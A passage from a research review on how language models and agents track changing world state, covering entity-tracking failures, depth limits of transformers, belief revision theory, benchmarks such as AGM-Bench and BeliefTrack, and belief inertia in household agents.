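Tang and colleagues then wrote 300 examples of each kind of test in which the shortcut should give wrong answers. The percentages are how often the model wrongly left out an object, as though it had disappeared from every box.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an object from a box it was never in | The hat is in Box 3. The text removes "the hat" from Box 0 and asks about Box 3. | 84% | 49% |
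| Two boxes holding the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. The text removes the one in Box 0 and asks about Box 3. | 56% | 27% |
| Putting a removed object back | The text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it into Box 0 and asks about Box 0. | 62% | 1% |

The hat test is the hardest to interpret, because a person told to take the hat out of Box 0, when the only hat is in Box 3, might reasonably assume that the speaker had named the wrong box. That explanation doesn't apply to the two pills, and the larger model still lost track of the second pill more than a quarter of the time.

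With the best choice of layer, erasing the tag brought back the missing object in 66% of the 13B model's failures with the hat and 73% of its failures with the pills. The figures for the 70B model were 59% and 74%. This is good evidence that the tag causes these failures. Erasing the tag repaired only 24% of the 13B model's failures with the peach, probably because the model also has to work out that the put came after the remove.

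The larger model, at 70B, almost never failed the peach test. If a tag suppressed the peach regardless of what happened next, the model would have failed far more often, so it must have some way to let a later "put" override the removal. The experiments don't show what that is. Putting something back is the most ordinary of the three situations for an agent, which may delete a file and then create it again. The failure nearly disappeared in the larger of these two older models, so it can't be assumed to occur in current ones without testing them.

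### Why one pass can handle only so many changes

Tracking also has a theoretical limit, which applies however well a model is trained. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) defines state tracking as working out the state of the world after a sequence of updates described in a text. Its simplest example is a light switch. To know whether the light is on after many flips, one only has to know whether the number of flips was odd or even, and the order does not matter.

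With five balls in five positions, the order of the swaps matters. If the text swaps positions 1 and 3 and then positions 3 and 5, the ball that began in position 1 ends in position 5. If the swaps come in the opposite order, it ends in position 3.

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the words at once, and only later layers can build on its results. If a model handled one swap per layer, it would run out of layers after a few dozen swaps.

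The model can use fewer layers by combining swaps in pairs. One layer could merge swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement and swaps 3 and 4 into another, and the next layer could merge those two results. Eight swaps then take three rounds, and a thousand take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but the number of layers is fixed, so for any given model some sequences are too long.

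Fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, while tracking five objects through any number of swaps is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹. If the two classes are different, which is widely believed but unproved, fixed-depth transformers cannot solve this tracking problem. Merrill and colleagues showed that the same limit applies to common state-space models such as Mamba, an alternative to transformers. A simple recurrent network, which updates a stored state after every word, can learn the task with one layer.

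Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how much depth is enough. For any problem of this type, they proved that a transformer with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers can handle n steps, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. They translate this into about 107 steps for a 32-layer model and 440,000 for an 80-layer one. With the rounding that their formula requires, the figures are 64 and about 262,000. These are lengths that a network with suitable weights could certainly handle, which doesn't mean that ordinary training produces such weights.

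They also trained small transformers on a version of the five-object task and recorded the longest sequence each could track with at least 95% accuracy. Adding about five layers doubled that length. Their fitted line predicts about 55 steps for a 12-layer model and about 310 for a 24-layer model. Widening the layers helped far less, since doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven steps.

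The boxes task has at most twelve operations and Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so that model's mistakes are probably not due to a lack of depth. Many facts in an agent's log don't require a long calculation either. If a line says the door is now closed, the model can ignore everything earlier about the door. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) distinguishes this kind of lookup, which it calls recall, from state tracking. Depth matters more when each change depends on the result of the previous one and the text never reports the outcome, as when a script swaps names among dozens of files.

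### What written reasoning changes

When a model reasons in writing, each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. It can write down the order of the balls after each swap and read that order before applying the next swap, so each pass has to compute only one change.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more generally that, with T steps of written reasoning, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logical operations can solve. In the paper's experiments, written reasoning greatly improved accuracy on rearrangement tasks, especially for models with few layers.

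According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), reasoning that grows in proportion to the length of the input lets a transformer solve sequential problems it otherwise couldn't, while reasoning that grows only with the logarithm of that length adds little. Roughly, writing a note after every change is enough to keep track of the current state, but writing a few notes about a very long series of changes may not be.

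In CodeLlama-13B, the information at the box number about what had happened to an object grew weaker as operations increased. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning also helps by dividing a long history into short stretches, so the model does not have to rely on a signal from far back in the text.

### Models that do represent the whole state

The best-known evidence that a transformer can represent a whole world comes from Othello, a board game in which one move can flip many discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small model that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. Probes could recover the position of the discs from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations to match a different board, the model's predictions changed to suit that board, so the model was using the information.

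*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and repeated the test. It matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

The Othello research also gives a reason to be careful when interpreting failed probes. In the original experiment, linear probes did poorly and only more complex ones recovered the state of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that linear probes work well when trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. The global probes on the boxes task were also linear, so they may have missed a record that the model stores in some other form. The evidence for the removal tag is more secure because it comes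 from experiments that changed the model's answers and from failures that Tang and colleagues predicted.

The two sets of results are compatible. Whether an Othello move is legal can depend on discs all over the board, so a model that has to predict a legal move at every turn benefits from representing the whole board. In a text about boxes, a model can predict most words without knowing what any box contains. Tang and colleagues also point out that their texts name each object directly, so the model can find the relevant phrases later and has less need to keep a record.

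Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) showed in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that a model can represent the right state at every step without updating it step by step. They trained small models, mainly Pythia and GPT-2, to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements, and found no evidence that the models applied the rearrangements one at a time.

Some of the models instead combined neighbouring stretches of the sequence, much like the pairing method for swaps. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. They then found the right order among the rest by combining stretches. Models that used this odd-or-even shortcut generally did worse on long sequences. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned.

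Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length they had trained on and failed abruptly beyond it. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use either method on ordinary language, and the results on the boxes task suggest that the models tested there use neither.

### Do these results apply to agents?

The models that Tang and colleagues tested are old, had no training as agents, and answered without reasoning first. They read a finished text that ended by naming the box to look up. An agent's log keeps growing and rarely ends by naming the fact to look up, so the model must work out which facts matter for the next action.

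*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) describes a test much closer to agents' work. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had to archive the unlocked files in a folder without touching the locked ones. At the start, the agents saw whether each file was locked. After every second command, up to three times, a background process changed one file's lock status and reported the file's name but not its new status.

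When Qwen3-8B did not reason first, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each command. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%.

Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the models directly whether each file was locked. They scored the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the last value in the log was still correct. When later changes had made that value wrong, it scored 0.28, which is worse than guessing because the model tended to repeat the old value. Reasoning raised the score to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on the outdated values with or without reasoning.

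Qwen3-8B's answers suggest that it finds the last line stating a value and gives too little weight to a later line that implies a change. Lack of depth can't explain this, because tracking a lock that changes back and forth is the same problem as tracking the light switch, and there were at most three changes.

Most of the bad commands had a different cause, though. Qwen3-8B acted on a locked log file without reasoning 112 times, and in 106 of those cases the log plainly described the file as locked and the file had not changed since. The model could have avoided these 106 mistakes without tracking anything.

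In a separate test on saved histories, Mouseli and Moayedi placed a correct table of all the locks just before the command. This lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate only from 49% to 32%, whereas the rate was 6% when the model used its own reasoning. Filler text of the same length made almost no difference. The reasoning evidently helped the model both work out the state of the files and connect it to what the task allowed.

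The reasoning agents also worked out the state from scratch at each turn. Deleting their earlier reasoning from the prompt made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B in eight-turn episodes, but in sixteen-turn episodes, keeping that reasoning lowered the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

The model's written reasoning strongly affected its actions. Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B histories in which a file was locked, along with reasoning the model had written for otherwise identical histories in which the file was unlocked. The model then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with none when it used its reasoning for the true history. For an agent that reasons before acting, a mistake in the written reasoning may therefore matter more than a misleading tag in the activations.

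Other studies have found maps in agents' activations, but the agents did not have to build those maps themselves. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes reconstructed a grid from the activations of gpt-oss-20b, which could see the whole grid. In *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the agent could see only part of the grid, and probes correctly identified 96% to 98% of the cells as free, blocked or not yet seen. But the software wrote everything the agent had discovered into the prompt at every step. The probes therefore show that the models read the map accurately, but not whether they could have built it from the log.

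The three models that Luo and colleagues tested still made poor choices even with the map available. In 34% to 58% of the grid decisions, a probe could identify the best move from the model's activations, but the model chose a worse one.

*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) reports that agents that had to build the map themselves often failed even small mazes, and that some did worse than a program moving at random. This fits the view that models don't reliably keep a map they can update, but an agent with a good map could also fail because it plans poorly.

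### Which agent errors this could explain

The removal tag could plausibly cause errors when an agent handles several things with the same name. Suppose two folders each contain a file called "settings", and the agent deletes one. A model with a strong tag might act as though both were gone. It might also treat a file as deleted after running the delete command in the wrong folder, where it had no effect. Nobody has yet traced such an error in an agent to the tag, and a model that reasons first could avoid it by writing down which file it deleted.

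If agents tend to look up the last stated value, that could explain why they miss changes that the log only implies. It would also fit the strongest models' weakness on HalluWorld's causal questions, but some of those models reasoned at length, so their weakness may have a different cause.

Neither mechanism can explain why an agent still believes a door is open after it has swung shut unseen, or why an agent correctly reports that the way is blocked and then walks into the wall. When a sign contradicts what an agent has just seen, the model may have found both pieces of text and still have to choose which to rely on.

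## Contradictory observations: deciding whether the world changed or a report was wrong

Suppose line 3 of an agent's log reads "The garden door is open" and line 40 reads "The garden door is closed". The agent is looking for a dog that can only have left the house through that door. Where the agent should now believe the dog is depends on why the two lines disagree.

| What happened | The door now | The dog |
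|---|---|---|
| Line 3 was wrong | Closed, as it was all along | Still in the house |
| Someone shut the door after line 3 | Closed | Perhaps in the garden, unable to get back in |
| Line 40 is wrong | Open | Perhaps in the garden, free to come back |
| The lines describe two different doors | One open, one closed | Perhaps in the garden, having left by the open door |

An agent that always believes the latest line will be right about the door both if line 3 was wrong and if someone has shut the door since. But it needs to know which of these happened to decide whether to search the garden.

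Logicians have proposed different rules for *revision*, which corrects a belief that was wrong about an unchanged world, and *update*, which changes a belief because the world has changed.

### Rules for revision

The standard theory of revision, AGM, takes its name from the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It treats an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them. This is an idealisation, since nobody believes every consequence of their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* lists six basic postulates for bringing a new sentence into the set. One requires the new set to contain all its own consequences. The other five are easier to see with the door:

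- *Success*: an agent that learns that the door is closed believes that it is closed.
- *Consistency*: the agent's beliefs do not contradict one another afterwards, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- *Inclusion*: the agent adds only the new belief and whatever follows from combining it with the old ones.
- *Vacuity*: if the new information contradicts nothing the agent believed, the agent gives nothing up.
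- *Extensionality*: the wording makes no difference, so "closed" and "not open" have the same effect.

*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes revision as two steps, following the philosopher Isaac Levi. The agent first removes whatever conflicts with the new belief, then adds that belief.

The removal often involves a choice. Suppose the agent believed the door was open only because it believed that the gardener was at work and that the gardener always leaves the door open. Once it learns that the door is closed, it has to give up at least one of those two beliefs. In the method Alchourrón and colleagues studied, the agent considers the largest sets of its old beliefs that don't imply an open door, selects the best of them, and keeps only the beliefs that all the selected sets share. If it is surer of the gardener's habits, it concludes that the gardener isn't at work.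 If it can't choose, it gives up both beliefs.

The postulates don't determine which old beliefs are best, so two agents can follow all the postulates and draw different conclusions from the same report.

### Rules for update

Katsuno and Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that no single set of postulates suits every purpose, and that the AGM postulates need drastic changes to describe update. Aravanis (2021) describes their main example in *Relevance in Belief Update*. An observer looks into a dim room and can tell that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. The observer then learns that the book is not on the table.

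| | A closer look shows that the book is not on the table | A robot makes sure that the book is on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| If the book was on the table | Ruled out | Both are now on the floor |
| If the magazine was on the table | Still possible | The magazine is still on the table |
| Where is the magazine now? | On the table | Unknown |

Under the AGM postulates, the observer concludes in both cases that the magazine is on the table. The new information contradicts nothing the observer believed, so Vacuity and Inclusion require adding it to the old beliefs. This is good reasoning after a closer look, but after the robot's visit it amounts to concluding that the magazine moved onto the table when the robot moved the book. Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates instead require the observer to work out separately how each possibility would change and keep all the results.

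Aravanis proves that even these postulates are too permissive, because some methods satisfy all of them and still imply that the magazine is on the table. Aravanis therefore adds a requirement that an update not change unrelated facts.

An agent cannot always use AGM when a report was wrong and Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates when the world changed. *Belief Update Revisited* (Lang, 2007) gives a counterexample. An observer knows that either Alice or Bob is in the office, but not both, and that each tends to stay once there. The observer then sees Bob leave. The world has changed, and the observer should conclude that the office is empty, because Bob was in and so Alice was not.

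Katsuno and Mendelzon's approach doesn't allow that conclusion, because it never uses a new observation to rule out a past state. It therefore keeps the possibility that Alice was there all along. Lang concludes that the approach describes the effect of an action whose result the agent doesn't observe, like an order to "make sure the door is closed".

Lang also shows that ordinary revision can handle an observed change if each belief carries a time. For the agent's log, this gives four statements:

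- The door was open at line 3.
- The door has stayed as it was since then.
- The door is closed at line 40.
- Both lines are about the same door.

They can't all be true, and each explanation in the opening table rejects a different one. The agent can therefore treat the whole problem as a revision, even if it concludes that the world changed. The POMDP calculation for the door combines an update (its prediction step) with a revision (its use of the reading).

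### Why the latest report should not always win

An agent that obeys the Success postulate every time it reads a message can never decide that line 40 is wrong. Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern raised this objection in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* (1998), arguing that the postulate is often undesirable when observations are imprecise or noisy. In the earlier calculation with an unreliable sensor, for example, the agent should still have considered "open" very slightly more likely after one reading of "closed".

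Friedman and Halpern give another example in *Belief Revision: A Critique*, first presented in 1996. A scientist who believes that heavy things fall faster drops a heavy textbook and a very light novel from the tower of Pisa, and they land together. The scientist probably won't abandon the belief after one trial, but might after several.

They also question the AGM postulates' implication that learning something one already believes changes nothing. A second reading of "closed" should make an agent with a noisy sensor much more confident, but a set of plain sentences cannot record the added confidence.

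One defence of AGM is that it applies only to information the agent has accepted as true. Friedman and Halpern think this is reasonable but point out that deciding when to accept something is difficult. Another defence, specifically of the Success postulate, is that the agent learns only that a message *said* the door was closed. The agent can be certain of that, but it still has to work out what the message implies about the door. The postulates are therefore useful for checking what an agent does with a report it has accepted, but they are a poor guide to which reports it should accept.

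*Belief Change in the Context of Fallible Actions and Observations* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2006) directly addresses how to decide whether the world changed or a report was wrong. Its method assigns a plausibility to every action and every state at each point in time, so it can represent mistaken perceptions, failed actions and outside events together.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the agent could score each unusual event in the garden door example by how surprising it would be, add up the scores in each explanation, and choose the explanation with the lowest total. If a wrong message scores 2 and someone shutting the door unnoticed scores 1, the agent should conclude that someone shut the door. If the agent had been watching the door throughout, an unnoticed shutting might score 5. The best explanations would then be that line 3 is wrong or that line 40 is wrong, each with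 a total of 2. Another message saying "closed" would favor the explanation that line 3 is wrong, because line 40 could then be wrong only if the new message was wrong too, for a total of 4.

### AGM-Bench

*AGM-Bench* tested seven leading models against the AGM postulates in 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. All the models usually accepted the new information (Success) and avoided contradicting it (Consistency). But they systematically violated Inclusion and another postulate, Preservation, which the benchmark uses to test whether unrelated beliefs stay unchanged. An agent with this fault might learn that the garden door is closed and also change its belief about where the lamp is.

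The benchmark also tested sequences of revisions. AGM places few constraints on revisions after the first, so the benchmark used extra postulates by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. Friedman and Halpern retell an example from Darwiche and Pearl that shows why the extra postulates are needed. Someone sees a strange animal, takes it for a bird, and then notices that it is red. An expert explains that it is a mammal. Under one proposed method, which obeys the AGM postulates at every step, the observer then stops believing that the animal is red.

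Over a series of revisions, the models in *AGM-Bench* kept relying on information that a later message had withdrawn, but they also gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. A general instruction to be more or less willing to change beliefs would presumably reduce one error and increase the other. Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were better than ordinary chat models at a single revision, but they got worse faster over a series.

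Those two reasoning models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better. A high score on Success also doesn't show that a model can handle noisy environments, since a model that believed whatever it read last would score perfectly.

### BeliefTrack and its surviving hypotheses

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark meant to separate two errors, changing beliefs too much and changing them too little. It has two tasks. In *Rule Discovery*, a host thinks of a rule about three numbers and tells the model whether particular triples fit it. From a list of possible rules, the model must name every one that is still consistent with the evidence. *Circuit Diagnosis* works the same way, with possible faults in a circuit instead of rules and instrument readings instead of triples.

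The correct belief state is the set of hypotheses not yet ruled out, and a program can calculate it exactly. For example, there might be four possible rules: the numbers ascend, their product is positive, their range (the largest minus the smallest) is at most 5, and their sum is greater than 10.

| Message from the host | Surviving rules |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 fits | Ascending, product, range, sum |
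| 6, 4, 2 fits | Product, range, sum |
| 1, 2, 9 does not fit | Range |
| 3, 4, 5 fits | Range |
| Correction: 1, 2, 9 does fit | Product, sum |
| A confident remark that the rule must be "ascending" | Product, sum |

The triple 3, 4, 5 is redundant, so the model should keep its answer. The correction is harder to handle because the model has to drop the range rule and restore the two rules that the mistaken result had eliminated. It must not restore "ascending", because 6, 4, 2 still rules that out. The final remark contains no evidence and should have no effect.

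BeliefTrack counts three kinds of failure:

- *Failed stay*: the evidence leaves the correct set unchanged, but the model gives a different set.
- *Failed update*: a correction changes the correct set, but the model doesn't give the new one.
- *Failed isolation*: the model succeeds without irrelevant remarks but fails when the host adds them.

The hidden rule never changes during a game, so the model is correcting a mistaken record of a static world. Xu and colleagues call this an update, but in this report's terms it is a revision.

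Failed stay and failed update also don't correspond exactly to changing too much and changing too little. A model that gave the same wrong set throughout would fail to "stay" without changing its answer. After a correction, a model could fail by keeping the range rule, which changes too little, or by bringing back "ascending", which changes too much.

Xu and colleagues investigated this by stopping the conversation and asking a model to rank all the candidates. In failed-stay cases, correct hypotheses fell in the ranking although the evidence hadn't changed. In failed-update cases, hypotheses that a correction should have restored often stayed near the bottom. This suggests that the two scores largely reflect opposite errors. But the model sometimes ranked a correct hypothesis first and still left it out of its answer, so it had trouble both forming beliefs and reporting them.

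### How often models fail

In a pilot study on 135 Rule Discovery cases with irrelevant remarks, Qwen3.5-Plus made errors in 46.7% of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 31.9% and GPT-5.2 in 20.0%. The full experiments used two much smaller models. The older one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had failure rates of 97% to 99% on all three measures in both tasks. The percentages below are for the newer one, Qwen3.5-9B.

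| | Rule Discovery: stay | Update | Isolation | Circuit Diagnosis: stay | Update | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| With extra instructions | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
| Trained on Rule Discovery | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| Trained on Circuit Diagnosis | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

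These rates look worse than they would in an ordinary test. Xu and colleagues ran every case three times and counted it as failed if any of the three runs failed. If a model fails each run independently with probability p, it fails a case with probability

1 − (1 − p)³

A failure rate of 47% could therefore come from a model that fails only 19% of its runs. Some cases are harder than others and a model tends to fail the same ones repeatedly, so the true per-run rate is probably higher, somewhere between 19% and 47%. The strict rule makes sense if an agent needs to be reliable, but it makes the figures hard to compare with those from other benchmarks.

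The isolation figures are even harder to interpret. A run counts as a failure if the model succeeds without the remarks and fails with them, which can happen by chance. If the remarks had no effect on a model that gets three in four runs right, and its errors were independent, it would still fail 46% of cases on this measure. The test also had only 43 isolation cases per task for Qwen3.5-9B.

But luck can't explain everything, because the kind of remark mattered. Confident assertions of a wrong answer did the most damage, more than flattery or time pressure. This fits HalluWorld's finding that a false notice can override what a model has seen.

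Failures also became more common as the relevant evidence moved further back in the conversation. More redundant turns led to more failed stays, and a longer gap between a mistaken result and its correction led to more failed updates.

### Instructions, training and steering

The extra instructions spelled out the correct procedure: keep a list of valid evidence, discard anything the host had corrected, check every candidate again, and restore those that fit. The newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, did no better on stay and update cases with this advice, and failed nine more of the 100 update cases in Rule Discovery. Its failures evidently weren't due to a lack of instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved somewhat. In Rule Discovery, for example, its failure rate on stay cases fell from 99% to 79%.

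Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and is rewarded for better answers, worked much better. The reward was the number of hypotheses in both the model's set and the correct set, divided by the number in either set. If the correct set is {product, sum} and the model answers {product, range}, it scores one third. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on Rule Discovery, its average failure rate across both tasks fell from 65.3% to 18.1% with this partial credit, compared with 31.1% when they rewarded only perfect answers.

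Training on Rule Discovery cut failed stays on that task from 47% to 6% and failed updates from 60% to 8%. None of the hidden rules in the test had been the answer in a training game, so the model hadn't simply memorised them. The same training also helped in Circuit Diagnosis, where failed stays fell from 43.2% to 20.0% and failed updates from 62.7% to 21.4%. But both tasks involve crossing items off a list, so these results don't show that the training would help an agent in a house or a file system.

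The trained models also got better at ignoring irrelevant remarks, although Xu and colleagues had left such remarks out of the training. Some of this improvement may be due to the effect of luck described above, because a more reliable model fails by chance less often.

Xu and colleagues then tried to get the same benefit without changing the model's weights. They measured the average difference between the trained and untrained models' activations and added it to the untrained model's activations just before it answered. This *steering* reduced failed stays by 78.6% and failed updates by 92.3% in Rule Discovery, but by only 20.7% and 23.5% in Circuit Diagnosis. The lower figures are a better guide to the effect of steering, because Xu and colleagues chose its strength and location using the same Rule Discovery cases on which they scored it.

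BeliefTrack also gives the model help that real environments rarely provide. The host labels each correction, and the prompt tells the model not to revise old evidence without one. The model therefore never has to work out whether the earlier report was wrong, the world has changed, or the new report is wrong. An agent using a terminal may see a file listed at one step and get "file not found" at another, with nothing to show which of these happened.

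Errors under such easy conditions are a bad sign for agents, but good scores after training don't show that a model can decide which report to believe. The training might also cause problems. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much may become less responsive to legitimate feedback. In ordinary use, a confident remark from the user is often evidence.

### When the evidence cannot settle the question

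Agents can't resolve some conflicts, however well they reason. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (August 2026) studied such conflicts using 541 cases about 40 fictional people. In each case, an assistant has notes about a user and receives a request that leaves out the fact needed to interpret those notes.

In 193 cases, each note is right in a different situation. For example, the best way to reach a colleague may depend on whether they are away on a posting. In 121 cases, the user keeps changing. For example, they might adopt a sleep schedule, abandon it and try again. In the other 227, sources disagree. A written insurance policy might require a separate claim for each item, while someone has said an exception applies, and the assistant doesn't know whether that person had the authority to grant one.

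Two other models marked the answers out of 20, with up to 4 points for each of five qualities. Even when given all the notes, the best of the five models tested averaged less than 15. The models were better at noticing a conflict than at acting sensibly on it. When a user's habits kept changing, they scored about 3.5 out of 4 for reporting the notes faithfully, but only 0.65 to 1.03 for matching their confidence to the evidence and less than 0.7 for asking about missing information. For example, a model could report that a user had abandoned three sleep schedules, then recommend a fourth as if the user would keep to it.

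Yang and colleagues also tried fixed rules, such as believing the most recent note, the majority of the notes or a preferred kind of source. These rules always give a definite answer, even when there is little evidence for it. In the cases where the right note depended on the situation, the majority vote was tied 28.0% of the time. Yang and colleagues wrote every case so that no single answer would be justified, so the results don't show that such rules are useless in general.

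Their alternative has the model choose an action before it writes its answer. It can commit to one answer, make its advice conditional, ask the user, verify the facts, defer the decision or suggest something reversible. The model is instructed to choose the least cautious action the evidence justifies, and to be more cautious when a mistake would be more serious. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o all matched their actions to the evidence better with this method, but Gemini's answers also left out more of the relevant information, so its overall score barely changed. Some of the gain was expected because the marking scheme rewards the kind of caution the method encourages.

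An agent can keep two possibilities open only if its memory keeps the evidence for both. Yang and colleagues had four memory systems extract notes from long series of conversations. Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. When a system saves only one side, the record looks consistent and the model has no evidence of a conflict.

These cases concern people's preferences and affairs, where often only the user knows the missing fact. An agent in a house can usually go and look at the door, so it less often has to act while uncertain. It should keep both possibilities open when its evidence doesn't clearly favour one and what it should do depends on which is true. If it only wants to go into the garden, it can try the door and lose a turn at most. If it is about to lock up for the night and hasn't checked where the dog is, it should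 allow for the dog being outside.

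## Belief inertia: when an agent sees new evidence and does not use it

In one household task, an agent has to put a clean knife on the countertop. It goes to a table, and the game lists the objects there, including a knife. The agent then writes that the table has many items but it still needs to find a knife, and it goes to search a drawer. The list was accurate, and nothing in the house had changed since the agent read it. Wang and colleagues describe this case in *Seeing Isn't Believing* and call the fault *observational neglect*.

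Someone who saw only the trip to the drawer could explain it in at least four ways:

| Explanation | Did the log mention the knife? | If asked, "Is there a knife on the table?" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never saw the knife | No | "No", or a guess |
| It forgot the knife | Yes, many turns ago | "Yes" at first, "no" later |
| It read about the knife but didn't take it in | Yes, on the last turn | "No" |
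| It knew about the knife but acted otherwise | Yes | "Yes" |

Wang and colleagues tested whether forgetting could explain their cases by cutting the log down to its last two turns, which left the agent with little besides the crucial observation. The fault persisted in 95% of cases.

They also counted how often neglect occurred in ALFWorld. It appeared in 77% of failed runs and 7% of successful ones for an agent trained to imitate expert runs, and in 70% and 7% for an agent trained with reinforcement learning. The difference was much smaller for an agent that was only prompted, with neglect in 20% of failed runs and 10% of successful ones. These figures don't establish that neglect caused the failures, because failed runs usually last longer and so give the agent more chances to overlook something.

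### Probing what the agent expected

Wang and colleagues explain neglect by *belief inertia*: the agent forms an expectation about what its action will reveal, then keeps it when the observation contradicts it. To test this, they put yes-or-no questions about the world at the end of the log. Instead of letting the model write an answer, they read the scores (logits) that it gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and calculated

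s = score for "yes" − score for "no", given the log

b = the same difference, given no log

A = y × (s − b)

where y is +1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". Subtracting b removes any general leaning toward one answer that the wording of the question causes. A positive A means that the log has moved the model toward the truth, and a negative A means that it has moved the model away from it.

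Suppose the model scores "yes" at 5.0 and "no" at 5.5 after reading the log, so s is −0.5. Without the log, it leans slightly toward "no", and b is −0.2. The log has therefore moved the score by −0.3. There is a knife on the table, so y is +1 and A is −0.3.

Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases of neglect from their trained agents and asked the relevant question at three points in each:

| When they asked | The log ended with | Average value of A |
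|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The previous observation | Near zero |
| After the action but before its result | "Go to the table" | Clearly negative |
| After the result | The list of objects, including the knife | Slightly higher, but still negative |

On average, the agents had no strong expectation beforehand, formed a wrong expectation once they had acted, and corrected it too little when they saw the result. ALFWorld's messages are reliable, so one clear message should have been enough to correct it.

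The negative value in the last row is less informative than it looks. Wang and colleagues chose the 100 cases because the agent's next written thought ignored the observation. In a separate check, the probe's answers matched the agent's next thought 92% to 96% of the time, so the probe was almost certain to give the wrong answer in these cases.

The wrong expectation in the middle row is the more interesting finding, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether agents' expectations are equally wrong when they go on to use the observation properly. If they are, the wrong expectation can't explain the failure. The expectation may even have been reasonable, since most surfaces in a house have no knife on them, and an agent that has already searched several might expect the next to have none.

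The shifts are also small, with all the averages between about −0.4 and 0.1. If these are plain differences in scores, as the formula implies, a value of −0.4 would lower a 50% chance of the right answer to about 40%. Some beliefs may be much stronger than the average suggests, but Wang and colleagues' word "stubborn" seems too strong for a shift of this size.

### Telling the agent the true state

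Wang and colleagues then took the same cases and added a description of the environment's true state to the end of the log. The average A became positive, and both the imitation-trained and the reinforcement-trained agents completed markedly more of the tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that failure to update beliefs was the main obstacle, and that the agents could reason well enough once their beliefs were corrected.

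The second conclusion is fairly safe, but the first is less so because the added text may have done more than correct a belief. It may have included facts that the agent had not yet observed. It also put the important fact at the end of the prompt, where position alone may have given that fact more influence on the model's output.

An experiment by Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, suggests that agents are more likely to use evidence they find when prompted to consider it. They planted complete solutions in the environments of agents working on computer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b came across the solution file in 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37%. When they interrupted the agent at the moment of discovery and asked it to consider whether anything it had observed might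 be relevant, the rate rose to 53%. The interruption added no facts about the task, although its timing was a hint.

This comparison also distinguishes neglect from inertia. A file called "solution.sh" doesn't contradict anything the agent believes. Yet in about half of the Terminal-Bench runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the file and left it alone, its reasoning over the next three turns never mentioned the file. A second model classified these runs and found none in which the agent had suspected a trap. Agents can evidently overlook a useful observation without holding a contrary belief, and this may explain some of Wang and colleagues' cases.

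### Estimate, verify, update

Wang and colleagues' remedy, *Estimate-Verify-Update* or EVU, has the agent write three things before it chooses an action:

1. *Estimate*: what it expected its last action to reveal.
2. *Verify*: whether the observation confirms or contradicts that expectation.
3. *Update*: a new belief state, which is a short description of where the agent is, what it holds and what it knows about the objects that matter.

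The agent carries the belief state into the next turn instead of the full log. In the knife task, the new belief state records that there is a knife on the coffee table and none on the desk, shelf or side table.

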